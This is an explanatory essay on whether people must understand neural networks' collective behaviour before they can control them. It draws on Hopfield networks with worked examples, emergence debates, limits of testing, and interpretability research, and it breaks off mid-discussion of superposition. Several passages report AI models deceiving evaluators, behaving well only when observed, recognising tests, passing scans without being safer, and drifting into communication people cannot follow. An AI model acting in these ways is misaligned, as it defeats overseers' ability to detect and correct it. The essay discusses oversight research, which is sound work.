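# Understanding the collective behaviour of neural networks as a condition for controlling them

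## What a network's components are and what its collective properties are

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through many simple arithmetical elements. Language models such as ChatGPT are neural networks, as are most image-recognition systems. Engineers can write down exactly what each element does, but nobody can list in advance everything the network will do. The physicist John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for early work on such networks, has warned that they may have hidden, unwanted behaviour. Whether people must understand a network's collective behaviour before they can control it depends partly on the facts and partly on what "collective", "understand" and "control" mean.

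### Units, weights and training

The elements are called neurons, or units. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed rule to the total. One common rule, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

Suppose a unit receives the numbers 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, its weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and its bias is −0.5. The products of the inputs and weights are 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6. Adding these to the bias gives 0.7, which the unit passes on as its activation. If the third input drops to zero, the activation falls to 0.1. If the first input then falls to 0.5 as well, the total is −0.3 and the activation is zero.

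Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. One formula describes a whole layer, a = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, W is the table of weights with one row for each unit, and b is the list of biases. Most of today's language models use a design called the transformer, which alternates layers of this sort with attention modules that carry information from one position in a text to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, describes both in only a few lines of formulas, though the tables of weights that go into them are enormous.

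Training fills in those tables. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) illustrates the procedure with a picture of a rabbit that a network labels a turtle. An error function measures how far the output is from the desired one. The backpropagation algorithm then calculates how fast the error would change with a small change in each weight. The training program repeatedly shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, a method called gradient descent.

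Suppose we apply one such step to the unit above, and the correct output is 1.0. The error, measured as the squared difference, is 0.09. Its rates of change are −0.6, −0.3 and −1.2 for the three weights and −0.6 for the bias. Subtracting a twentieth of each rate from the corresponding number gives weights of 0.83, −0.385 and 0.36 and a bias of −0.47. The same inputs now produce 0.8875, and the error falls to about 0.013. Real training repeats this over a vast number of examples, in networks with up to trillions of weights.

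So nobody writes the finished weights, and nobody could, because nobody has a numerical recipe for telling rabbits from turtles. People supply the examples and the error function, and the optimiser finds weights that work. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Their example is a small transformer that researchers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would do the sum with simple carries, but the network learned to use a Fourier transform, a method that breaks a signal into waves. The researchers worked this out only afterwards.

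### One unit, or a direction across many

The activations of a layer form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per unit. The vector matters because a network can represent a property of its input either in the activation of a single unit or only in a particular combination of many units' activations.

A layer of two units is enough to show the difference between components and collective properties, provided its activations can be negative as well as positive. Suppose a rabbit in a picture pushes the activations along the direction (0.8, 0.6) and a turtle pushes them along (0.6, −0.8). A picture of a rabbit might then give (4, 3) and a picture of a turtle (3, −4). The first unit is high for both animals. The second is positive for the rabbit and negative for the turtle, but if a picture contains both, the activations add up to (7, −1), and the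 second unit is slightly negative although a rabbit is there. The sum of 0.8 times the first activation and 0.6 times the second is 5 for the rabbit alone, 0 for the turtle alone and 5 for the two together, so the layer represents "rabbit" in a combination of its units rather than in either one.

Researchers call such a represented property a feature. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should correlate with the thing it stands for, and that raising or suppressing it should change the network's behaviour in the matching way. They add that features need not line up with the axes in the residual stream, the running total to which each part of a transformer adds its output, because no operation there singles out the axes. ReLU acts on each unit separately, which gives features in a ReLU layer some reason to line up with individual units. Many units in real networks are nonetheless polysemantic,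 meaning that they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation, superposition, is that a layer holds more features than it has units. Treating features as straight directions is also an approximation, since researchers have found some that do not fit this description.

In the ordinary sense, a network's "components" are its units and weights, and researchers can inspect everything about them. The word can also mean features, which researchers have to find. Two researchers may disagree about whether they have found them.

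### Properties of the whole

Magnetisation is a good physical example of a collective property. The Ising lattice, a standard simplified model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnetic elements called spins. Each spin is in one of two states and interacts only with its immediate neighbours. *More Really is Different* (Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues, 2008) defines the lattice's magnetisation as the proportion of spins in state 1, which is a property of the lattice and not of any single spin. A heap of coins also has a proportion of heads, but the coins do not affect one another, whereas the overall arrangement the spins settle into depends on all their local interactions together.

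A collective property of a network belongs to the network as a whole and depends on how its parts interact. Examples are the ability to translate a sentence and a tendency to refuse certain requests. "Collective" here refers to the parts of one network. The collective behaviour of groups of AI agents that exchange messages is a separate subject.

A property can be collective without being mysterious. In *Varieties of Emergence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2002) remarks that if "emergent" meant only that the whole has a property its parts lack, filing cabinets and decks of cards would have many emergent properties. The definition needs a further condition, and there is disagreement about what it should be.

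### Anderson's argument

The classic text is *More Is Different* (1972) by Philip Anderson, a physicist who worked on solids and other systems of many particles. Anderson fully accepted reductionism, the view that everything obeys the same few fundamental laws. He rejected a conclusion that some of his colleagues drew from it, that only the people who study those laws do fundamental work and the rest is application. That conclusion also requires what he called the constructionist premise, that someone who has the laws can start from them and rebuild the universe. Anderson argued that reductionism does not imply this premise, because one may be able to trace every whole back to its parts and still be unable to derive the whole from them.

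He supported the point with a series of molecules of growing size. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of quantum mechanics favour neither orientation of the pyramid, so the molecule turns inside out some thirty billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it inverting at a measurable rate. A sugar molecule of about forty atoms keeps its handedness permanently, and in some crystals an electrical asymmetry will last longer than the age of the universe. The same symmetrical laws govern all these systems, but the large ones stay in asymmetrical states. Physicists call this broken symmetry, and it produces properties such as the rigidity of solids.

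All of this is consistent with the laws, but somebody who had only the laws would hardly know what to look for. Anderson challenged his readers to predict ammonia's flipping from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the molecule as a pyramid. His strongest example is superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. Physicists explained it only thirty years after they had every fundamental law they needed.

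The physics probably does not carry over to neural networks, at least not directly. Broken symmetry concerns large numbers of similar parts under symmetrical laws, whereas training gives each unit its own weights. Anderson himself doubted that there was a useful parallel between simple many-particle systems and truly complex biological or cultural ones. The logical point still holds, however, because it does not depend on the physics. Knowing all the units and weights does not by itself mean knowing what they do together.

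He also expected synthesis, from parts to whole, to be "all but impossible", but thought that analysis, from the whole down to its parts, could be fruitful. A researcher who has seen a network do something odd and looks inside for the cause is doing analysis. Finding hidden behaviour requires synthesis, because the researcher has to work out from the weights a behaviour that nobody has yet seen.

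### Surprising, or impossible to derive

Anderson's article has become the rallying text for emergence, although the word does not occur in it, as the biographical memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025) notes. People who use the word often conflate two claims, which Chalmers separates. A property is weakly emergent if it is unexpected, given the principles that govern the parts. It is strongly emergent if it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from facts about the parts.

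His example of weak emergence is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Patterns called gliders move across the grid. They are hard to guess from the rule but can be derived by working through the steps. He lists "connectionist networks", an older name for neural networks, among the cases that can be deduced in the same way, perhaps with great difficulty. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

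Even experts show this confusion. In a commentary on Hopfield's prize, Wettlaufer and Hansson (2024), both former members of the Nobel Committee for Physics, first describe emergent behaviour as behaviour that one cannot predict from the rules of interaction alone, and then as behaviour that one cannot explain by how the parts interact, which is a much stronger claim. Readers of Anderson divide over the same distinction. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) finds strong arguments in his article against the reductionism he professed. Luu and Meißner (2019), in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective*, hold that the behaviour of atomic nuclei follows in principle from the particles inside them, even if the calculation may be out of reach in practice. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, works through four examples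 in which one can deduce novel and robust behaviour of the whole, so that emergence and reduction both hold.

The best case that some collective properties really cannot be derived from a system's components comes from Gu and colleagues. They showed how to encode a cellular automaton in the lowest-energy state of an Ising lattice. Some automata can carry out any computation, and no general method can tell whether an arbitrary computation will ever finish. Gu and colleagues made the lattice's magnetisation depend on the outcome of the computation, and so proved that no general method can compute the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions. But the proof applies only to infinite lattices, and they concede that most scientists take finite systems to be computable.

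A trained network is finite, and running it on a given input shows exactly what it does with that input, or the exact odds of each output if the program chooses among outputs at random. Leaving consciousness aside, its properties can therefore be emergent only in the weak sense. But running the network on every input is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10^470 possible inputs of a hundred words. People lack a shorter description that covers the inputs they have not tried. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes such a description the minimum requirement for any claim of emergence. It takes fluid dynamics as the model, where an engineer predicts the flow of water from a few large-scale quantities without referring to molecules. There is no guarantee that a network has a comparable description.

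Weak emergence also depends on how hard an observer finds the deduction, which is why Chalmers calls it a psychological property. A network behaviour that surprises everyone this year may be routine to predict once somebody has the right concepts, so it may not stay emergent.

### What "precondition" can mean

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network and how that produces its behaviour. Researchers in its mechanistic branch try to reverse-engineer the network's computation from features, units and the connections between them. Control here means the ability to predict, bound and correct what a system does, including in untested conditions.

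Some definitions of understanding include control. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as more precise control. That ability is a sensible aim for a research field, but the definition is a poor starting point for asking whether understanding brings control, because it makes some control part of understanding by stipulation. For that question, it is better to define understanding as a true account of how the network computes what it does, and to leave open what anyone can do with the account.

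Calling understanding a precondition of control means that control is impossible without it. A single case of reliable control over a network that nobody understands would refute this as a general claim, though it could still hold for particular jobs. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is necessary for verifying that a model lacks some capability, because tests of behaviour can only show that a capability is present. They also think it is necessary for guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested.

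Researchers could identify a mechanism correctly and still be unable to control what it produces. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention on a well-established mechanism may work in one setting but not carry over to another model or task. In that case, understanding the mechanism would not be enough to fix the behaviour, though people who call for more understanding often seem to hope it will be.

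The most modest reading of the claim is that understanding a network helps people control it but is not required. Testing whether it helps takes more than a single case, because it requires comparing how well people do the same safety task with and without knowledge of the network's internals. Barez and colleagues observe that much of the field has assumed that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

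## The view that understanding must come before control

On 8 October 2024, the day he won the Nobel Prize, John Hopfield told a press conference at Princeton that AI unnerved him because he did not understand it well enough to know its limits. According to *Nobel-winning physicist 'unnerved' by AI technology he helped create*, an agency report carried by CGTN, he was used to technologies that could do both good and harm, having seen two powerful ones, biological engineering and nuclear physics, arise in his lifetime. He called understanding "an essential need of the field".

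Hopfield also gave a physicist's reason. People who build a system out of interacting parts have some collective properties in mind, but the system may not have those properties once all the interactions are present. The builders therefore cannot know whether "some spontaneous but unwanted thing is lying hidden in the works".

His illustration was ice-nine, from Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-nine is a form of water whose molecules lock together in an unfamiliar way, so that it stays solid at room temperature, and one crystal of it converts any water it touches. Its inventor meant it to help soldiers cope with mud, but it freezes the world's oceans. The comparison is close because every molecule in ice-nine is ordinary, and the danger comes from an arrangement that water could always have taken but never had.

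Hopfield put the link between understanding and control most bluntly in a telephone interview the same month, published by the Nobel Prize as *John J. Hopfield Interview* (2024). He said that when things look very powerful and you don't understand why, that amounts to not understanding how to control them. He wanted to know how the microscopic physics gives rise to the properties of the larger system, and was not satisfied to hear that the mathematics works if one goes deeply enough into it. That need not mean following every part, since he also remarked that someone who studies storms does not go back to colliding nitrogen molecules.

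Taken literally, "precondition" means that there is no control without understanding. Hopfield may not have meant it so strictly. Princeton University's *Princeton’s John Hopfield receives Nobel Prize in physics* (2024) reports that he compared AI with gene editing, for which he and other scientists drew up ethical guardrails a few decades ago. Much about genes was still unknown then, so he seems to have accepted that some kinds of control can come before full understanding.

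Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the prize, also called for research that day, but one of his worries was different from Hopfield's. He said there are very few examples of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Fully understanding how a network works would remove Hopfield's worry but would not obviously remove this one.

### The network of 1982

Hopfield had been working on collective properties for more than forty years. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982), he asked whether useful computation could arise spontaneously among many simple neurons, much as magnetic domains arise among many atoms. He saw such emergence as desirable. The computation he had in mind was a memory searched by content. Given the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)", it should return the full reference to a physics paper by Kramers and Wannier, ideally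 even if the name is misspelled "Vannier".

His network has N units, and every unit can influence every other. Each unit is in one of two states. Hopfield wrote these as 1 and 0, but the arithmetic is simpler with +1 and −1, the form that the Princeton physicist William Bialek uses in an appreciation of Hopfield's work, *Moving boundaries* (Bialek, 2024). Write sᵢ for the state of unit i and wᵢⱼ for the weight between units i and j. The field on unit i is the weighted sum of what the other units are doing:

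hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ

The update rule is to pick a unit at random, set it to +1 if its field is positive and to −1 if its field is negative, and then pick another. The state is stable once every unit has the same sign as its field.

To store a set of patterns, one sets the weights by a formula, in which pᵢ is the state of unit i in a given pattern:

wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all the patterns, with wᵢᵢ = 0

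Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two units if they have the same value in it and subtracts 1/N if they differ. Such weights are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in the 1940s that connections between brain cells grow stronger when the cells are active together.

A single number shows why the network settles down. Hopfield defined the energy of a state as

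E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

If unit i changes by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢhᵢ. The update rule moves a unit only towards the sign of its field, so Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and the energy falls. There are finitely many states, so it cannot fall for ever. The energy is like a landscape with a stored pattern at the bottom of each valley. A damaged version of the pattern is a point on the slope, and the network moves downhill to the full pattern. States that nearby states evolve towards are called attractors.

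The proof needs the weight from i to j to equal the weight from j to i, which the storage formula guarantees. Bialek points out that, surprisingly, each weight in that formula depends on the states of only two units, yet the valleys are a property of the whole network. One can therefore program a collective property without looking at the network as a whole, but one can also create valleys one did not intend.

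### A memory that nobody stored

Eight units are enough to show this. Suppose somebody stores the patterns shown in the first three rows of the table below, using the formula with N = 8.

| State | Stored? | Field on each unit, in the unit's own direction | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + + + + − − | yes | 5/8 on all eight | −2.5 |
| + + + + − − + + | yes | 5/8 on all eight | −2.5 |
| + + − − + + + + | yes | 5/8 on all eight | −2.5 |
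| + + + + + + + + | no | 9/8 on the first two, 1/8 on the other six | −1.5 |

The units fall into four neighbouring pairs whose members agree in all three patterns, so the weight within each pair is 3/8. Units 1 and 2 have a weight of 1/8 to each of the other six. Every remaining weight is −1/8.

Unit 7 is −1 in the first pattern. Its partner, unit 8, is also −1 and contributes −3/8. Units 1 and 2 together contribute 2/8, and units 3 to 6 contribute −4/8. The total is −5/8, which has the same sign as unit 7, so the unit stays at −1. Every unit in every stored pattern passes the same check.

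If all eight units are set to +1, unit 7 receives 3/8 from its partner, 2/8 from the first two units and −4/8 from the middle four. The total is 1/8, which is barely positive but enough to keep the unit at +1. Every other unit's total is also positive, so the all-plus state is stable even though it was not stored. It is a blend of the three stored patterns, in which each unit has the sign it has in most of them.

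No single weight is enough to identify the all-plus state. The largest weights only indicate that two units agree, and twelve of the network's twenty-eight connections are negative, which works against the all-plus state. The state is stable because of the combined effect of all the weights on all eight units.

Counting the stable states makes Hopfield's 2024 remark precise. With only the first pattern stored, the network has two stable states, the pattern and its mirror image, because reversing every unit leaves the energy unchanged. With the first two patterns stored, it has four, as expected. With all three stored, 14 of the network's 256 possible states are stable, rather than six. The extra eight are blends like the all-plus state. Someone who checked the network exhaustively after the second pattern was stored would have found nothing wrong and had no hint of what the third would do.

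A single wrong unit can lead the network to a blend. If the network starts in the first pattern with unit 8 wrongly set to +1, two units have the opposite sign from their fields. Unit 8 has a field of −5/8 and would flip back to −1, while unit 7 has a field of 1/8 and would flip to +1. The network recovers the memory if the random order picks unit 8 first, but settles permanently in the all-plus blend if it picks unit 7 first. The two outcomes are equally likely, as they are for a single error anywhere in any of the three patterns, though the blend it can lead to varies.

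Hopfield found such states in his simulations. He stored five random patterns in networks of 30 units and started them from random states. About 85% of the runs ended in a stored memory and 5% ended very near one. The remaining 10% ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning".

Storing too many patterns produces a worse collective failure. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network recalled five patterns almost perfectly. With fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest turned into quite different patterns. Hopfield put the limit at roughly 0.15 patterns per unit and found that exceeding it makes both old and new memories irretrievable, unless the network has some way of forgetting. The physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky later calculated the limit as about 0.138, or 138 random patterns in a network of 1,000 units. Bialek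 describes the change as a true phase transition in very large networks, like the loss of magnetism in a heated magnet. Below the limit, the network settles close to one stored pattern; above it, the final state bears almost no resemblance to any of them. The eight-unit network is well over the limit, at 0.375 patterns per unit, and its memories survive only because any two of its patterns agree on exactly half the units and so do not interfere.

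### What physicists could work out

Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky worked out which unwanted blends of stored patterns are stable in a large Hopfield network with few patterns. They also showed that enough random noise in the updating destabilises these blends while the stored patterns remain stable. For the eight-unit network, one can find all fourteen stable states by hand.

They are also enough to find a repair, which is to delete the connection between units 7 and 8. In the all-plus state, this lowers the field on each of these two units from 1/8 to −2/8, so the state is no longer stable and the network moves from it to the first stored pattern. All three stored patterns remain stable, because the field on every unit still has the same sign as the unit's state and a size of at least 2/8. Six of the eight blends disappear. Nobody would choose this connection by looking at the weights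 one at a time, because it is among the four strongest in the network and all three patterns support it.

Hopfield found a use for a state that had not been stored as a memory. In his version of the model, the state with every unit at 0 is always stable, but the network seldom settles into it. If the threshold each unit must pass to switch on is raised, the network often settles into that state when given an input unlike any stored memory. An engineer can then treat the all-zero state as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

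In this system, understanding did bring control in the full sense of predicting, bounding and correcting its behaviour. But the system is unusually favourable, because a formula sets the weights and the connections are symmetric, so a single energy function covers every state the network can be in, tested or not. When Hopfield tried random weights without the symmetry, small networks usually still settled into a few stable states, but some fell into cycles or wandered chaotically within a small region, and the energy was no longer certain to fall at each step. A modern language model has weights found by an optimiser, and nobody knows of an energy function that would cover its states in the same way. The Hopfield network shows how an unwanted collective state can exist without being detectable in any one part, but it cannot show that language models contain such states, or that anyone could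 calculate them if they did.

### The argument in three steps

Hopfield gave a warning and an analogy. The case for putting understanding first can be set out more formally:

1. Training selects a network for its behaviour on the training examples and leaves the mechanism open.
2. Tests cover only some of the conditions in which people will use the network.
3. So assurance about the untested conditions has to come from knowledge of what is inside.

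A single unit illustrates the first premise. Suppose it receives two numbers, the first equal to 1 if a picture shows long ears and the second equal to 1 if it shows grass. It should output 1 for a rabbit and 0 for a turtle. In the training pictures, every rabbit sits on grass and every turtle on bare sand. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give no errors, so the training error provides no basis for choosing between them, and neither would more pictures from the same collection. But for a rabbit on sand, the three sets of weights give 1, 0 and 0.5.

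Large networks have far more room for this. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour that was not in the examples. The rabbit detector also shows why the third step is attractive, because anyone who reads its two weights can see what it will do with a rabbit on sand without having a picture of one.

### What testing can and cannot bound

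Testing can establish an upper limit on a network's failure rate. Suppose testers run a network 10,000 times on independently chosen inputs and see no failures. If the true chance of failure on each run is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore set the limit at about 0.03% with 95% confidence, since at any higher rate they would probably have seen at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, the limit is three divided by the number of trials.

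For many products, an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate would be excellent. But a popular AI system may handle a billion requests, and 0.03% of a billion is 300,000. The true number of failures could be zero, and the test result is no reason to expect 300,000, but it can't rule that many out. Lowering the limit to one failure in a billion uses would take about three billion clean trials. Nobody needs that much assurance if each failure is a clumsy sentence, but 10,000 clean trials are nearly useless if a single failure could be catastrophic.

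The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 10,000 inputs are 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the network treats all rewordings of a question alike, the testers have only 100 independent trials and the limit rises to about 3%.

A more serious assumption is that inputs in use will resemble those in the tests. Suppose the eight-unit network is tested 10,000 times, each time starting from an exact copy of a stored pattern. It will pass every trial, however many are run, because the stored patterns are stable. The limit of 0.03% is correct for inputs of that kind. But if users supply patterns with one unit wrong, the network fails half the time. The limit does not apply to these inputs because the testers never sampled them.

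Language models depart from the assumption in at least three ways. First, some harmful behaviour may depend on a rare condition. If the condition occurs once in a million inputs, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of including it, whereas a billion uses will include it about a thousand times. Second, people search for failures deliberately rather than at random, for example by looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into doing what its developers trained it to refuse. Third, a model may be able to tell a test from real use, and if so, the tests may show only how it behaves when tested.

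Instead of sampling at random, testers can search for failures as an attacker would, and they will generally find far more that way. But unlike random sampling, such a search doesn't give them an upper limit on the failures they missed, because nobody knows how to calculate one from a search that found nothing.

The first two premises are solid, but they don't fully support the conclusion, which overlooks the possibility of making a system safe by limiting the effects of its outputs, whatever happens inside it. Defenders of this option often cite the steam engine, which people ran and regulated before they had a theory of heat.

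The conclusion also assumes that knowledge of a network's internals will apply to the untested conditions. The energy function does apply to them, because it holds for all 256 states of the eight-unit network. But if researchers check their account of how a language model performs some task on a few hundred prompts, that account is a generalisation from a sample, much like a test result. It may well be a better guide than a test result, because a mechanism that explains many cases gives some reason to expect the next case to follow it. To support the third step, though, the account would have to hold for inputs that nobody has checked, which is a demanding requirement for any explanation of a large network.

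### Amodei's race

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the best-known recent case for this view in April 2025. His essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* starts from the same first premise, that developers do not understand how their own systems work. He borrows his colleague Chris Olah's description of generative AI systems as grown more than they are built. He calls this lack of understanding essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

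He thinks many of the risks people associate with AI follow from this opacity. Developers find jailbreaks only by chance, but if they could see clearly how a model works inside, they might be able to block all of them systematically. Banks and other users with much at stake hold back from using AI because nobody can set firm limits on a model's errors. In some cases, such as mortgage decisions, the law also requires an explanation that nobody can give.

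Amodei's strongest example is deception. Training might produce a network with a tendency to deceive people, and watching its behaviour is a poor way to find out, because a deceptive network would also behave well under observation. Amodei likens this to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists, which might reveal something but is unreliable. More trials do not help, since each may have the same flaw. This argument depends less than any other argument for looking inside networks on contested estimates of how likely failures are, but it does depend on networks being able to sustain such deception. In April 2025, Amodei conceded that the evidence for this came from somewhat artificial experiments and that he had seen no solid evidence from real-world use.

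He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would very probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems, and scan it again. He adds a warning, which follows from the argument's first premise, that developers should be very reluctant to train a model directly on the scan results. Such training may produce a model that passes the scan without being any safer, and a scan is useful only while it remains an independent check.

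In the essay, Amodei wrote that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic's own goal was nearer and more modest, that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He considered the work urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, before the MRI was ready, and he found it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

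As of October 2026, the target year has not begun. The goal is also loosely worded, since "most" problems could leave out the rare and well-hidden ones for which testing is weakest. When he wrote the essay, Amodei thought researchers had found only a small fraction of the concepts represented in even a small model. The sceptical AI Frontiers article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* reports that experts increasingly disagree about whether such research is worth pursuing. Amodei's optimism also deserves some caution because, as he acknowledges in the essay, Anthropic has a large interpretability team and hopes to gain a commercial advantage from its work.

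His policy proposals show how he thinks understanding could come first. He wants companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release, but he does not want governments to require scans yet, because nobody could say what such a law should specify. He also supports restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of a year or two would let democratic countries use some of it to make interpretability work before they build the most powerful systems. He expects competition to make any slowdown impossible without such a lead.

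The essay does not hold that control is impossible without understanding. Amodei writes that the race is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems, and a footnote describes interpretability as one tool among others for reducing risk. He also lists things, such as economies, that people understand and sometimes control in principle but not in detail. On most points he holds the modest reading, on which understanding helps. On deception he comes close to claiming that understanding is necessary for a particular job. "Unacceptable" is a different kind of claim, about which systems people ought to deploy, and one could agree with it while believing that an opaque system might turn out to be perfectly controllable.

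### Horvitz and West: understanding can shrink

Hopfield and Amodei both treat understanding as something people do not yet have. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a computer scientist at EPFL in Lausanne, are also concerned that people could lose what understanding they do have. Horvitz had observed in *A Moment in Time for AI* (Horvitz, 2024) that neural networks' capabilities were emerging faster than people's understanding of the principles behind them. In June 2026, he and West published an editorial in *Science* on trends that could widen that gap.

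TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* gives Horvitz and West's reasons. Developers increasingly use AI systems to design and refine other AI systems. Each round may improve performance while people learn less about how the result works, which Horvitz and West call operational opacity. AI agents also exchange more messages with one another, and their communication may drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow. Agents that work with someone for a long period can also build a detailed picture of that person's preferences and fears, so AI systems get better at modelling people even as people's understanding of them declines.

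The first of these trends bears on the argument about testing. When people choose the training examples and the error function, they at least know what they selected for. If an AI system makes those choices, people may lose even that knowledge. Horvitz and West propose that systems which contribute to their own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine. But a system's explanation of itself is also behaviour, so somebody would still have to check it against the system's internal workings.

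Horvitz and West share Amodei's doubt about tests, because models' answers may reflect what the evaluators expect as models become better at recognising an evaluation. They want developers to supplement standard benchmarks with tests closer to real conditions of use. Liu Xia (2026), summarising the editorial for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, reports their view that monitoring behaviour is far from enough and that people also need to see how AI systems reshape human goals and judgements.

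Horvitz and West ask for much less understanding than Hopfield did in his interview. They think people need enough insight for meaningful oversight but do not have to grasp every parameter. Even partial understanding is useful, in their view, if it helps people catch a risk before it becomes too deeply embedded to undo. This weaker version of the necessity claim requires some understanding but not full understanding. It is more plausible than the strong reading but harder to test, because the editorial does not specify what an overseer would have to know about a given system to have "enough" insight.

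They also say that control depends on people staying interested, not only on solving the scientific problems. People may "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI" as it becomes part of everyday life. A working scan would then not help much, because somebody has to want to run it and act on an unwelcome result.

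## The view that the whole can be understood by building up from its parts

The scan Amodei hopes for would require knowing what to look for inside a network and how those things work together. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to provide both. Proponents of its ambitious version hold that units and weights are the wrong parts to start from, much as atoms are the wrong parts for explaining how a heart pumps blood. They think that if researchers can find better parts and work out how they connect, they can build up an explanation of the whole network, including its unwanted behaviour.

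### Three claims from 2020

The programme's founding statement came from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. After thousands of hours spent studying individual units, mostly in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, they made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions in a layer's activations.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study as rigorously as the features.
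3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its claims about neural networks speculative and models them on three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept the first two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

The best evidence for the first two claims comes from curve detectors, units in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. When Olah and colleagues generated images to excite such a unit as much as possible, they got curves. When they gradually rotated a photograph that excited one unit, that unit stopped responding and the unit for the next angle began to respond. The weights also fit this interpretation, since each curve detector receives input from simpler curve detectors in an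 earlier layer, with positive weights along the arc of a curve and negative or near-zero weights around it. The researchers then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their theory of how it worked, and their version behaved much like the original. This is synthesis in Anderson's sense, building a whole from its parts, though the whole here is one small circuit.

Some larger circuits were surprising. InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head with two separate pathways over several layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later units respond to either orientation. Detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would have been much easier, and nobody would have learned of the separate pathways from the final units' responses alone.

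The evidence for the third claim was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors in four different image networks. If the claim turned out false, circuits would still be worth studying, but researchers would have to start again with each important network.

Olah and colleagues also conceded that statements about circuits are much narrower than statements about a whole network's behaviour. They hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break the broader statements down into statements about circuits. The building-up view depends on that hope, and in 2020 they thought they had only begun to understand a single network.

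It was already clear that units with several meanings were an obstacle to this approach. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings. Sometimes the network mixes features it has already separated. One layer has a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels, but the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

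### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues reproduced this mixing in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to draw. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list of activations, then computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b) as an approximation of the original list. Each column of the table W is the direction of one feature.

In one experiment, the network had two units to represent five features. When the features were usually present, it learned to represent only the two most important. When each feature was rare, it learned to represent all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon and neighbours 72° apart.

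To read off a feature, the network multiplies the activation vector by that feature's direction. If only that feature is present, at full strength, its reading is 1. The other features also get nonzero readings because the directions overlap. The reading is 0.31, the cosine of 72°, for a neighbouring feature and −0.81 for a feature two corners away. If several features are present, their contributions to each reading add up.

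| Features present | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | Reading of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 only | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the first row, if the network subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero, only feature 2 is left, at 0.69. Slightly larger weights bring it back up to 1. This is why a negative bias is useful in superposition.

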